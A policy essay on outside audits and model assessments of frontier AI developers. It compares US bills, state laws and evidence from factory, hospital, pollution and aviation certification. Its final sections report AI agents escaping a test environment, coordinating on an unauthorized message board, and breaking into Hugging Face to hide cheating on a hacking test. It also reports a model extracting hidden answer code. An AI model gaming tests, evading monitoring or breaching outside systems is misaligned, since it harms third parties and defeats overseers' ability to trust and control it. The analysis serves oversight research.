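The compliance auditor would have a right of access to the records, staff and systems it needs, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The developer could require the auditor to read sensitive papers on the developer's premises without taking notes. The report would have to cover the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people in charge of the framework have enough power to carry it out. Larkfield's safety chief, for example, might lack the power to delay a launch despite having a senior title. An auditor could find this out by asking what happened the last time the chief tried to delay one.

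To become an IVO, an organization would send the Under Secretary a plan with the benchmarks, metrics and methods it means to use. The Under Secretary could license the organization only after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate. The bill does not prescribe tests of models, but an IVO could hardly judge a developer's safeguards without running some tests or looking closely at the developer's own. The IVO assessment is thus the only outside check in these American laws and bills that clearly covers both the developer and its models, apart from the one in a rival draft by Anthropic.

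### How Larkfield could pass the audit and fail the assessment

Suppose Larkfield is big enough to need both. Its framework requires staff to test each model for hacking ability before anyone in the company uses it. They ask the model 100 questions in an ordinary chat window, and if it answers fewer than 20 correctly, a manager may approve it for internal use. The new model gets 12 right, so the manager approves it, and engineers start using it as a coding agent with access to the company's servers.

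The compliance auditor finds the questions, the score, and a correctly dated signature. Larkfield passes because it has done everything it promised.

The IVO asks whether 100 questions in a chat window are a sensible test of an agent that will have tools and server access. It gives the model the same tools and two days to work, and the model breaks into 9 out of 10 practice networks. The IVO also finds that nobody reads the log of the agent's actions. It concludes that the framework is inadequate and recommends a better test, narrower permissions and somebody to watch the alerts.

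The gap between the two results might be smaller in practice. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of the bill's passage, and these might rule out such a weak test, though they would have to be quite specific to do so. The bill itself only lists topics that a framework must address, such as risk thresholds, cybersecurity and the decision to use a model internally, and Larkfield's framework addresses all of them.

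Conversely, a company can have an excellent framework that its managers ignore in the week before a launch. The compliance audit is designed to catch this, but it might do so up to a year later.

### What level of risk is acceptable?

The IVO has to judge whether Larkfield achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. This is firmer than ISO/IEC 42001, which lets a company choose its own limit. But the definition allows a surprising amount of risk if an IVO applies it as simple arithmetic.

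Say the coding agent is worth $300 million a year, and the IVO thinks there is a 10 percent chance each year that it will escape and carry out a cyberattack that costs $4 billion. The expected loss is $400 million a year, which is more than the benefit, so Larkfield fails. If better monitoring cuts the chance to 1 percent, the expected loss falls to $40 million and Larkfield passes. But Larkfield would also pass at 7 percent, with an expected loss of $280 million. Few people outside the company would be happy with that, especially as Larkfield gets most of the benefit and strangers would suffer most of the harm.

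An IVO could take a stricter view and demand a wide margin. The bill does not specify whose benefits count or how to weigh deaths against money. There is also no good way to estimate the probability of an accident that has never happened, so two careful IVOs could easily differ by a factor of ten, which is enough to change the result in this example. The Under Secretary could narrow these differences through the minimum requirements for assessments, and in my example would need to. Much of what the bill would achieve therefore depends on regulations that nobody has written.

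### After a bad report

A developer would have 14 days to explain its response to the IVO's recommendations. The IVO would then have a week to say whether the response was adequate, and the developer would send the government its own report, with the IVO's opinion, within 30 days of the original assessment. If the IVO concluded that a change in the model's abilities undermined an earlier favorable finding, it would have to report again within seven days. This would solve much of the problem of outdated certificates, as long as the IVO learns of the change. The Under Secretary could also order another assessment at any time, for instance after an incident.

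The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for developers that obstruct this process or mislead the government. It is less direct about developers that cooperate fully but don't fix the problem, leaving the Under Secretary to decide in regulations when corrective action is mandatory.

If an IVO found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, and then for renewable periods of 90 days. Because this power covers internal use, the Secretary could suspend even a model that has no customers, which is the case where the European rules are weakest.

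IVOs would have far more legal protection than TÜV Rheinland had in the breast implant cases. Victims could sue a licensed IVO over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed only for a death or serious injury caused by its willful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. A company that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack could not sue the IVO. One argument for this protection is that few organizations would take on work in which one mistake could bankrupt them. With the protection in place, the main penalty for a careless IVO would be losing its license. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the license if a model the IVO had verified turned out to fall short, unless the IVO had pointed out the fault and the developer had failed to correct it.

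### What would happen to the state laws

The bill would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the bill's targets. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that an earlier draft would have overridden state laws for three years, but the July text has no end date. If Congress passed the bill in 2027, the Illinois audits might never begin.

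The bill could leave a gap between state and federal rules. Its ban on state rules has no start date of its own, so it would apparently take effect as soon as the bill became law, and California could then lose the power to enforce its current framework rules. Developers would not need a federal framework or compliance audit until a year later. They would have longer to hire an IVO, until a year after the first license was issued. If the bill became law in March 2027, the licensing rules took the full 180 days and the first license took three more months, that deadline would fall around December 2028.

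A register of auditors like the one in AB 1405 would be more likely to survive, because the bill bars only obligations on developers.

The FRONTIER Act is still a proposal. It is a stand-alone version of part of a larger package, the Great American AI Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Several AI bills got through committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January must be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Smith thinks the election could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026).

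### Anthropic's alternative

In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill also relies on outside evaluators, who would assess both a company and its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the company could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, and the evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing an assessment.

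The evaluators would register with the department but would not need a license. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that evaluators could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them or decide what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, whom Hashim quotes, expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. The same could happen in Illinois, where the developer picks its auditor and no agency issues licenses. It would matter more under Anthropic's draft, which would also override the state laws, so that only Congress could raise the standard.

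Another big difference is who can stop a model. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, its users and the public, but critics complain that the draft does not tell it to consider the harm of not issuing one. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company could ask the department for a hearing on a 45-day suspension, but no court could review the order until it became final, unless the company argued that the law itself was unconstitutional. This is a weakness, because an administration hostile to a developer could do a lot of damage in 45 days. Hashim thinks Anthropic's experience of a hostile administration explains the draft, and also considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models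 that escape containment and automated AI research.

Anthropic has said it will revise the wording on state laws in its draft bill, which its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, called "not precise enough" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Cimino also described the draft as a translation of ideas Anthropic had published in June and said it did not include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, was not reassured, because he thinks a draft law shows what the company circulating it would settle for.

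### An auditor by New Year's Eve

The only outside audits with a deadline this year are voluntary. On September 29, the White House announced an accord with AI companies on the same day as an executive order, and the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. The accord contained four commitments and no dates. In December the six signatories agreed to dates, which Stan lists:

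- **By December 31, 2026:** form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.
- **By January 31, 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

Each company will hire its auditor a month before it must have the standards that the auditor would presumably check. An auditor hired that early might help write the standards and then review its own work, a conflict of interest that ISO/IEC 42006 forbids for certifiers. The published commitments do not specify what the auditor should examine, how much access it will get, or whether anyone outside the company will see the result. A company could therefore meet its commitment by signing a contract on December 31 for a review of only its paperwork.

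Anthropic or OpenAI could also use the accord to try out the kind of audit that Illinois will require in 2028, or a stricter one, and publish the findings.

### How certain does the auditor have to be?

Even the more detailed texts leave much of the auditor's job undefined. Illinois requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, which financial auditors have had for decades but nobody has settled for frontier AI. "Substantially complied" is just as vague. If Larkfield tested four of its five models on time and the fifth a week late, an auditor might overlook the delay or treat it as the most important finding of the year, particularly if the fifth model was the dangerous one. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers must report a "loss of control" within 72 hours, but the bill does not define the phrase. Larkfield's engineers could still disagree after 72 hours about whether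 an agent that copied some passwords and then carried on with its work was ever out of control.

The biggest omission in the rules is how thoroughly the auditor must investigate before reaching a conclusion. If Larkfield claims that it has no model more powerful than the one it sells, for example, the rules don't specify how much the auditor must do to check. The AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose are meant to fill this gap.

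At level 1, the auditors would have a few weeks to examine one system, with some confidential information. They might ask Larkfield for a list of its training runs and check that the list makes sense, but they would largely have to believe it. At level 2, which Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced developers to reach soon, the auditors would have more access, examine more of the company and rely less on what it says. They might compare the list with records of computing use and question the engineers separately. Levels 3 and 4 deal with the possibility that Larkfield is lying. The auditors would need continuing access instead of a single visit. At level 4 they should be able to detect a secret training run even if Larkfield had forged its records, which would take technology that does not exist yet.

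A law could specify one of these levels, but none of the American texts does, so a level 1 audit would probably meet Illinois's requirements. The FRONTIER Act gives examiners enough access for a more thorough audit but does not require the compliance auditor to use all of it.

Even a thorough check can leave the public with little information. Suppose Larkfield reports that AI has barely sped up its research, and lets an outside evaluator test the claim against its internal records. The evaluator concludes that the pace of research has doubled, mainly because of AI.

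No test of a finished model would lead to that conclusion, because the conclusion is about the pace of work inside the company. But Larkfield might redact the most informative evidence from the published review, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That reason would be plausible, since rivals would be interested in a detailed account of what sped up the company's research. Readers would still have to take the evaluator's word for the conclusion, with no way to check whether it was too gloomy or too generous.

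The FRONTIER Act would allow similar redactions to protect trade secrets, security and public safety. It would at least require developers to describe and justify them, and the government could see the full IVO report. The text is muddled on the compliance audit, because one clause has the developer send officials the redacted report, while another requires an unredacted copy of anything it redacts before publication.

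### Who is left out

None of these rules requires anyone to examine Eastmoor's loan assistant. The three state laws do not cover the bank because it has not trained a frontier model. The FRONTIER Act also uses "deploy" to mean making a model available to others, as Larkfield does when it sells access. The Act limits how states can regulate developers, but those limits do not apply to a company that is "solely a deployer", so Illinois or California could still regulate how banks use AI under consumer protection or civil rights law.

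Under the FRONTIER Act, a model's training computation includes the original run as well as later changes. If Eastmoor downloaded an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and retrained it on its lending records for a few thousand dollars, the bank could count as a frontier developer on a literal reading. It would not spend enough to need an audit, but it would have to report serious incidents and, if it offered the model to others, publish a report. The drafters probably did not intend this, and the EU's one-third threshold avoids the problem.

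Eastmoor could read Larkfield's published audit before buying from it and learn something about how seriously Larkfield takes its own rules. The audit would not help much with loans, because the laws define catastrophic risk by deaths, serious injuries and destroyed property. An assistant that wrongly turned down 10,000 applicants would not meet that definition.

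## Does certifying an organization make it safer?

The first audits under the Illinois law are more than a year away, and learning whether they make frontier companies safer will take longer. Factories, hospitals and airlines have had outside checks for decades, and researchers have measured some of the results. The factory studies are most relevant to Larkfield as a developer. The hospital studies are more relevant to Eastmoor as a deployer, because hospitals mostly use products that other companies make.

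### Careful companies may be the ones that apply

Imagine 200 software companies, half of them careful and half careless. The careful ones average 2 serious incidents a year and the careless ones average 6. Suppose 80 of the careful companies and 20 of the careless ones get a certificate, which changes nothing about how they work. The certified companies will average 2.8 incidents a year, and the others 5.2. Although the certificate prevented no incidents, a certifier could truthfully advertise that its clients have 46 percent fewer of them than uncertified companies.

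This problem, called selection, affects most research on certification. It can also make certification look useless or even harmful when it helps, if companies tend to seek certificates after a bad accident to reassure their customers.

Researchers can match each certified company with a similar uncertified one, but only on things they can measure, such as size, and they can't easily measure whether the chief executive cares about safety. They can instead compare the same company before and after certification, though other things may change in the meantime. The best method is to choose at random which companies get certified, but companies and regulators rarely allow this.

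### Factories with certificates

ISO 9001, an older standard related to ISO/IEC 42001, covers quality management systems. It concerns the quality of what a company sells, so any reduction in workers' injuries would be a side benefit. *From Quality Control to Labor Protection* (2017) gives a reason to expect one: programs aimed at a company's internal practices can have effects beyond their official goals.

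*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared companies in California that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that did not, studying nearly 1,000 in all. Injury rates fell slightly at the adopters, but the total cost of injuries did not. The adopters were also far less likely to go out of business. The standard may have made them better companies, or the certificate may have won them customers. It is also possible that companies expecting to close soon were unlikely to pay for a certificate, a difference that matching may not remove.

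*Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) covered more than 3,700 American facilities and found that joining ISO 14001, the standard for environmental management, improved their compliance with government regulations. Potoski and Prakash used a statistical model to adjust for the facilities' choice of whether to join. The result therefore depends on how well the model captures the reasons for that choice.

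ISO 14001 doesn't limit how much a factory may pollute, just as ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't limit how dangerous a model may be. But American factories already faced legal limits on pollution, which government inspectors enforced. The certificate seems to have helped companies meet those limits. A developer that writes its own limits may not get the same benefit.

### Hospitals with and without accreditation

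American hospitals that want payments from Medicare, the government insurance program mainly for older people, need an outside review. They can pay a private accreditor, usually the Joint Commission, or have a state agency inspect them. Lam, Figueroa and colleagues (2018), in *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals*, compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that states had inspected, using records of 4.2 million admissions. After adjusting for differences between the patients and hospitals, they got these results:

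| Outcome | Accredited hospitals | State-inspected hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, 15 medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, 6 kinds of surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of 5 stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Only two differences were statistically significant by the study's standards. Accredited hospitals had fewer medical readmissions, and state-inspected hospitals had higher patient ratings.

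Lam and colleagues conclude that accreditation has no meaningful association with mortality, which may be slightly too strong. The gap in medical deaths narrowly missed a significance threshold that they had tightened because they were testing several outcomes. If the gap is real, it is 4 deaths per 1,000 patients, which most patients would consider meaningful. But selection probably makes the accredited hospitals look better. About 93 percent of the state-inspected hospitals had fewer than 100 beds, compared with just over a third of the accredited ones, and hospitals with more money are presumably more likely to pay for accreditation. The study's adjustments may not have fully removed this bias.

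The study also can't show what would happen without an outside check, since every hospital in it had one. It is more useful for deciding between private and government examiners, a choice Congress also faces with AI. On this evidence, private accreditors did little or no better than state inspectors.

Pellegrini (2019) disputed the study in a column for the American College of Surgeons, citing a tally of 170 articles, of which 135 favored accreditation or certification and 4 were negative. Pellegrini also argued that researchers should measure the outcomes that accreditation is meant to improve. This is a fair point about any single measure. But a tally gives a weak study the same weight as a strong one, and journals may be less likely to publish studies that find no effect. Patients would also want to know if accreditation improved record-keeping but had no effect on deaths.

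The evidence is still fairly positive when limited to studies of patient outcomes. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* found 24 such studies, of which 15 reported benefits and 5 found none. But the comparisons that showed lower mortality came from only two accreditation programs, one American and one Danish.

Evidence from South Korea also favors accreditation. *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* followed the same hospitals over time and found that after accreditation, fewer patients died within 30 days of a heart attack or stroke. Staffing levels and the mix of patients had not changed significantly. Hospitals that met the accreditor's criteria for patient care also had lower mortality than those that didn't, which makes a real effect more plausible. Still, treatment may have improved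 everywhere during those years. *Comparison of Major Clinical Outcomes between Accredited and Nonaccredited Hospitals*, another Korean study, found somewhat fewer deaths from heart attacks at accredited hospitals but no improvement in readmissions or length of stay.

The choice of accreditor seems to matter less. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* (Kayfes, 2026) compared large American hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission with those accredited by a competitor, DNV. The two groups differed on only 1 of 24 measures, about what chance would produce. Lam and colleagues also found no consistent difference between accreditors. These findings are mildly reassuring about competition between certifiers, but the government had approved all of these accreditors. Illinois will not license its AI auditors, so they could differ much more.

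### While the inspector is in the building

A company can also pass an inspection without changing how it works the rest of the year. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patients admitted during Joint Commission inspections of 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012 with patients admitted in the three weeks before and after. Those admitted during an inspection were less likely to die within 30 days, and mortality returned to its earlier level after the inspectors left.

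Selection can't easily explain this result, because the study compared each hospital with itself a few weeks apart and the hospital didn't choose the inspection date. The most likely explanation is that staff were more careful while inspectors were watching. The result is good evidence that vigilance saves lives, but it also suggests that an inspection's effect doesn't last long.

Larkfield knows the date of each surveillance audit in advance, so its certifier would tend to see engineers at their most careful, with permissions tidied up and alerts answered promptly. Automatic records from the other 51 weeks would be more informative, as long as the auditor, not Larkfield, chose which ones to examine.

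Mexico had a more serious version of this problem. From 2003, the country used accreditation to decide which hospitals could treat patients under a new public insurance program. Gutiérrez, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare*, followed public hospitals from 2000 to 2017. By the end, 542 of the 962 hospitals were accredited. In hospitals run by the health ministry, deaths rose by 1.28 per 1,000 discharges after accreditation. One measure of bloodstream infections improved, but deaths from heart attacks and diabetes did not fall.

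Accreditation may not have caused the increase in deaths. Accredited hospitals might have begun receiving sicker patients, although Gutiérrez and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole increase. They cite earlier research suggesting that some hospitals met the criteria with mobile equipment or staff, or by sharing them with other hospitals. The insurance money went to state governments rather than directly to hospitals, so a state had a reason to get its hospitals through the inspection, but a hospital might get no extra money to maintain the standard afterward.

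Larkfield could do something similar by moving its best safety engineers to whichever product the auditors were about to examine. Everyone interviewed would answer honestly, but the auditors would still leave with a false impression of the company.

Customers can push certified companies to follow a standard more fully. In a survey of certified companies in China, Christmann and Taylor (2006) found that how fully a company followed the ISO 9000 quality standards depended on its customers' preferences, how closely they monitored it, and whether it expected them to punish failures. A bank that asks Larkfield for the records behind its certificate may therefore improve Larkfield's behavior as well as learn more about it. But few customers can monitor how a developer uses a model it doesn't sell.

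### The auditors of Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides the strongest evidence about auditors, from an experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how factories got their environmental audits. The auditors measured pollution from each factory's pipes and chimneys, so their work was closer to testing a model than to certifying a management system.

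Since 1996, highly polluting plants had been required to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year and sent a report to the regulator. The system had strong safeguards on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify any auditor who filed a false report.

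But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and hardly anyone checked the auditor's work. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, less than a proper audit usually cost. Auditors and plants both told the researchers that some reports sold for as little as $200. At that price, an auditor had little choice but to skip some measurements and make up the numbers.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the large cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned about half the plants to a new arrangement, which ran through 2009 and 2010.

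| | Usual arrangement | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Rechecks | Little oversight | Independent engineers repeated a random 20 percent of readings, without warning the plant |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, a fee of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely the auditor's readings matched the rechecks |

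Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also rechecked some plants under the usual arrangement, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with independent readings. The auditors had reported only 7 percent of these plants as over the legal limit for particles in smoke, but the engineers found that 59 percent were over it. The auditors had put 73 percent of the plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, though real pollution varies too much to cluster that way. The engineers found only 19 percent in that range.

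Across all the pollutants, about 29 percent of readings under the usual arrangement falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new arrangement reduced these false readings by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants where someone other than the plant had chosen and paid them, so the improvement didn't come only from attracting more honest auditors.

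### Did pollution fall?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new arrangement. A standard deviation is a measure of how widely readings are spread. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. Part of the measured difference came from a few extremely dirty plants under the usual arrangement. When the researchers capped the highest readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

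The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, an increase that could easily be due to chance. The plants that reduced their pollution were mostly the worst polluters, and many of them probably remained over the limits.

The regulator's response to violations probably explains this. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its utilities in over 70 percent of cases. For plants less than 50 percent over the limit, it did so in under 10 percent of cases. More accurate audits therefore gave plants little reason to change unless they were among the worst polluters.

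The same could happen with AI. An auditor might accurately report that Larkfield's internal agent has far too much access. Better auditing makes enforcement easier, but if no regulator or customer will act on the report, Larkfield has little reason to spend money on a fix.

Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so they can't say how much each one mattered. Reported pollution jumped when the pay for accuracy began, which suggests the pay helped. They also measured results for only two years, and over a longer period the engineers who did the rechecks might have started to collude with the auditors. They tentatively estimate that the new arrangement cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. The researchers later promoted the findings within Indian government agencies and at the American environmental regulator, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve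 pollution regulation in India*.

### Could AI auditing copy Gujarat?

Each developer in Illinois will have to hire its own auditor, much as the Gujarat plants did before the experiment and the French breast implant maker did. The state's requirements that auditors be competent and independent are useful, but Gujarat had similar rules and still got false reports.

A state or federal agency could instead collect a fee from every large developer and use it to pay auditors it assigns. Brundage and colleagues don't propose this, but they call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. They also want standard contract terms, so a company can't shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. They would have a nonprofit, modeled on the body that oversees American financial auditors,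 supervise the AI auditors, and it could revoke their accreditation.

Some model tests would be fairly easy to recheck. A second team could repeat a random fifth of the first team's malware tests on the same version of Larkfield's model, with the same tools and time limits. If the first team found that the model gave no useful help with malware and the second found that it gave plenty, the agency could investigate.

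Paying for accuracy would be harder. Two engineers who sample the same chimney a few days apart should get roughly similar readings, but two experts who examine the same model may disagree because one is better at drawing out its abilities. Paying the first team to match the second could discourage it from finding something the second might miss. Such a scheme would work even less well for judgments such as whether Larkfield's safety chief has enough authority. An agency could at least pay the first team a bonus for any serious fault that the second team confirmed.

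Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of fairly similar plants, whereas there are only a few frontier developers, and an auditor might need months to understand one. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor to a complex business for longer than a year. They note that auditors with few competitors may have more of a reputation to protect, but that this has not been enough to keep American auditing reliable without government oversight.

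### Four certificates for one flight

Aviation regulators certify both the product and the company. Before an American airline can carry passengers on a new kind of jet, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must give several separate approvals.

| Certificate | What it covers | Closest equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Type certificate | The design of the aircraft | An assessment of a model and its safeguards |
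| Production certificate | The manufacturer's ability to build aircraft that match the design | An audit of how the developer builds and releases its systems |
| Airworthiness certificate | One particular aircraft | A test of the exact configuration that a customer uses |
| Air carrier certificate | The airline, including its training, maintenance and management | An assessment of the deployer |

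An airline needs both its own certification and an aircraft of an approved design to carry passengers. Separating these approvals also makes it easier to see what went wrong after a failure. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX in flight because the aircraft had left the factory without four bolts. The approved design included the bolts, so another design review would not have helped, and the airline had not removed them. The fault was in the manufacturing, which the production certificate is supposed to cover.

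AI has nothing like aviation's full set of certificates. Eastmoor can use its assistant to help refuse a loan, and Larkfield can run its own coding agent, without any equivalent of the air carrier certificate. In running its own agent, Larkfield is like an aircraft maker that also operates an airline.

### When Boeing checked Boeing

The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, so the law allows it to delegate. At Boeing, employees authorized by the FAA did much of the checking on the agency's behalf while Boeing paid them. In effect, the FAA trusted Boeing to examine much of its own product.

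The 737 MAX included new software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that it was too high. During development, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful, letting it move part of the tail by 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. Some of the FAA officials reviewing the aircraft didn't know about the change. Boeing also got the FAA to agree to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

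The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings set off MCAS, the aircraft's automated flight-control software, on flights in Indonesia and Ethiopia. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

A congressional investigation in 2020 found that Boeing's authorized employees had been under pressure. In an internal survey from 2016, 39 percent of respondents reported signs of undue pressure. An auditor could have confirmed from an organization chart that Boeing had the required structure for independent checking, but the survey was better evidence of whether that structure worked.

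Delegation can work. American aviation regulators have used it for decades, and flying became far safer over that time. But the FAA relied on Boeing both to check its own aircraft and to report what had changed in them. An AI developer has the same two jobs when it tests its own model and decides which updates are significant.

In December 2020, Congress required aircraft manufacturers to tell the FAA more about safety-critical systems and gave the agency more control over the company employees who act on its behalf. An AI law could similarly let developers run routine tests but have outsiders examine any new ability of a model to act without human approval. Those outsiders could also question the developer's testers without their managers present.

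### Are there results for AI or security certificates?

There is no well-known study of whether ISO/IEC 42001 reduces harm from AI, and it would be hard to do one yet because the standard is only three years old and there are few frontier developers to compare. OpenAI and Anthropic both held certificates when their agents escaped test environments in the summer of 2026. Certified companies can therefore have serious incidents, but we can't tell from these cases whether the two companies would have had more without the certificates.

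Good evidence that ISO/IEC 27001 or SOC 2 prevents security breaches is also hard to find. Companies often get these audits because large customers demand them, and a company with large customers is a more attractive target for hackers. Certified companies might therefore suffer more attacks even if their controls are better.

Certified organizations might also notice more incidents. *The impact of hospital accreditation on quality measures* found that some recorded infection rates rose after an accreditation inspection, and suggests that better surveillance may be part of the reason. Similarly, if Larkfield starts reading its agents' logs because an auditor told it to, it will probably record more incidents. A study based on reported incidents could then conclude that certification had made the company more dangerous.

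Researchers could avoid this by creating the test cases themselves. Suppose 200 banks wanted ISO/IEC 42001 certificates for their loan assistants. A regulator could draw lots to decide which 100 went first and ask the rest to wait a year. At the end of that year, researchers would add the same 50 faulty recommendations to each bank's queue and count how many the loan officers caught. If the certified banks caught 30 on average and the others caught 29, certification would have done little to protect applicants from faulty recommendations, even if it had improved the banks' paperwork.

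## Which failures would each kind of check have caught?

Until somebody runs an experiment like that, the best evidence on what each check catches comes from past failures. Any claim about what a check would have found beforehand is an inference, and hindsight makes such inferences look more reliable than they are. The public cases are also a biased sample, because when a check works there is usually no disaster to report.

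### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had loosened their safeguards to see their full abilities and was running them in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. Containment failed, and from July 11 to 13 hundreds of AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI was both the developer measuring the models and the deployer running them on its own computers.

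Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, accounted for roughly 5 percent, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). The agents had already found a way to cheat on the test and broke in mainly to learn how the scoring worked so they could hide the cheating. OpenAI's version of the scoring did not check for that cheating, so the break-in did not help them.

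OpenAI had several chances to notice that something was wrong. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, which summarizes OpenAI's technical report.

| Date | Event | Response at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Training and testing continued |
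| June 27 | A security tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using the board | On-call staff decided not to stop the test |
| July 4–5 | Heavy activity by agents caused an outage | The security team repaired the affected service, and testing resumed |
| July 8 | Agents set up a new message board | Nobody intervened |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI knew |
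| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion | The next day, OpenAI asked whether the intrusion had affected its own data |
| July 19 | Another alert flagged unusual activity | Staff began stopping the tests |
| July 20–21 | Staff connected their agents to the break-in | OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to discover that its own agents were responsible. The company first contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

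The company had the information, but it had not reached the leaders who handled the July outage. They did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' messages mattered. They treated the outage as a security fault, and once their staff had fixed it, the tests went ahead.

### What the model tests had already shown

Outside testers had already found the relevant fault in one of the models. On June 26, about two weeks before the break-in, METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

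The cheating also affected METR's estimate of how long a task the model could complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if METR counted it as success. METR did not consider either figure reliable.

METR was nevertheless reassured about OpenAI, because the misbehavior was fairly open and the company's monitoring had caught incidents that it then shared with METR. METR thought this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. The next day, OpenAI's staff traced an alert to the message board and let the test continue. METR had seen only what OpenAI chose to share about its monitoring, and it warned in the same post that a normal test before release could not establish whether models were learning to evade that monitoring.

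OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) appeared on July 9, two days before the break-in. In OpenAI's tests, Sol could not carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target by itself. It went beyond what users wanted more often than its predecessor did, though still rarely. Both findings may be correct, but they concerned a product, and a model that was not a product carried out most of the break-in. About 700 agents took part and shared discoveries, and some could do far more reasoning than OpenAI's customers can get.

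A model assessment could probably have revealed the danger, but only if it had covered the unreleased model under the conditions in which OpenAI was using it. Those conditions included tasks that may have been impossible. The hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

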